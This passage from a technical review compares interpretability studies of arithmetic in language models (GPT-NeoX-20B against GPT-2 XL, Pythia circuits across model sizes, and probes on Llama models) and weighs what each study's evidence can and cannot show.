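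Baeumel and colleagues directly compared a model that can add with one that can't. They gave GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL the same questions, and translated the residual stream into a prediction after each attention and MLP step:

| | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Sums below 100 | 97% | 8% |
| Sums up to 520 | 79% | 0% |
| Predictions after attention and after MLPs | Very different | Very similar |
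| Where the input numbers appear | After attention only | After both |
| Correct answer | Emerges in later layers | Does not emerge |

In GPT-NeoX-20B, the predictions were almost all numbers after the attention step in a few layers, such as 9, 12, 14 and 21. The correct answer was the top prediction by about layer 33 for small sums, but for large ones it became likely only in the last layer, 44. GPT-2 XL's predictions got closer to the correct answer in the middle and later layers, then moved away again.

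The researchers also swapped attention outputs between two prompts in GPT-NeoX-20B. Replacing the attention output of layer 14 with the output from a subtraction prompt reduced the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. This confirms that attention in the stronger model carries information the model needs. They report no such experiment for GPT-2 XL, so the evidence that it lacks a division of labour is only observational.

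GPT-NeoX-20B is 13 times as large as GPT-2 XL and was trained on different text, so the comparison can't show whether the difference is due to size. Repeating the analysis on a GPT-2 XL fine-tuned to add would be useful. If attention and the MLPs had clearly different roles in that model, that would be good evidence that this separation comes with the ability to add and doesn't require a larger model.

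GPT-NeoX-20B is also weak at some problems, getting at most 12% right on those with three numbers, such as 75 + 16 – 48. In 62% of these three-number problems, no more than one of the numbers ever appeared as the top prediction after attention. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model fails because it does not bring enough of the numbers to the last token. But it often solves problems with two numbers when only one of them appears, so their method must miss some of the information that attention carries.

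### Larger models in the same family

Comparing models from one family removes some of these differences. Tigges and colleagues compared Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many checkpoints in each model's training. They used four tasks, none of which was addition. Three were choosing the right name, pronoun or verb form to continue a sentence, and the fourth was completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

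The circuit for each task was the smallest one found that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Larger models had larger circuits, but these tended to contain the same types of components and follow the same algorithm. During training, the attention heads that filled a role sometimes changed, but the algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes learned each task after training on a similar amount of text.

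This supports the idea that larger models keep the mechanisms of smaller ones, but less strongly than it appears to, because Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn. All but the weakest model ended up about equally good at these tasks, and there is little reason for a mechanism that already works to change in a larger model. Accuracy at addition, by contrast, varies enormously between models. The task closest to arithmetic, which is about years, requires a comparison rather than a sum. For that task, the researchers also tracked the attention heads but not the function of the MLPs, which do most of the computation in addition.

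The three Llama models that Naganna and colleagues studied allow a newer comparison, on arithmetic itself. Neurons that follow rules are important in all three. The clearest difference is in when a probe can first read the answer, which the researchers defined as the first layer where its accuracy exceeds 50%. On problems in symbols, the results were:

| Model | Layers | First layer where the answer is readable | Best probe accuracy |
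|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 14 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 18 | 89.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 19 | 92.4% |

The researchers number the layers from 0, so the 1B model has one layer left after the answer becomes readable, while the 8B model has 12. Those extra layers might let the larger model strengthen the right answer more, which would be a form of extension. Within each model, the answer becomes readable at the same layer whether the problem is in symbols, words or code.

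The lower probe accuracy in the 1B model is harder to interpret. The researchers tested the probes only on problems the model answered correctly, so the answer must have been present by the end of the computation. With more than 900 possible answers and about 8,000 problems, each probe had only about seven training examples per answer. The probes may have had too little data to learn how the smaller model represents each answer.

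Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, so their rule neurons may also come from that model. The similarity between the three is therefore weak evidence about what models of different sizes learn independently.

OLMo 2 would make a better comparison because its 32B model adds far more accurately than its 1B model, yet the 32B model's number embeddings show little sign of waves. If the 32B model's later layers built the same circles as the smaller models, it would differ mainly in how it first represents numbers. If removing any such circles did not change its answers, it would be the best candidate so far for a stronger model that adds in a different way.
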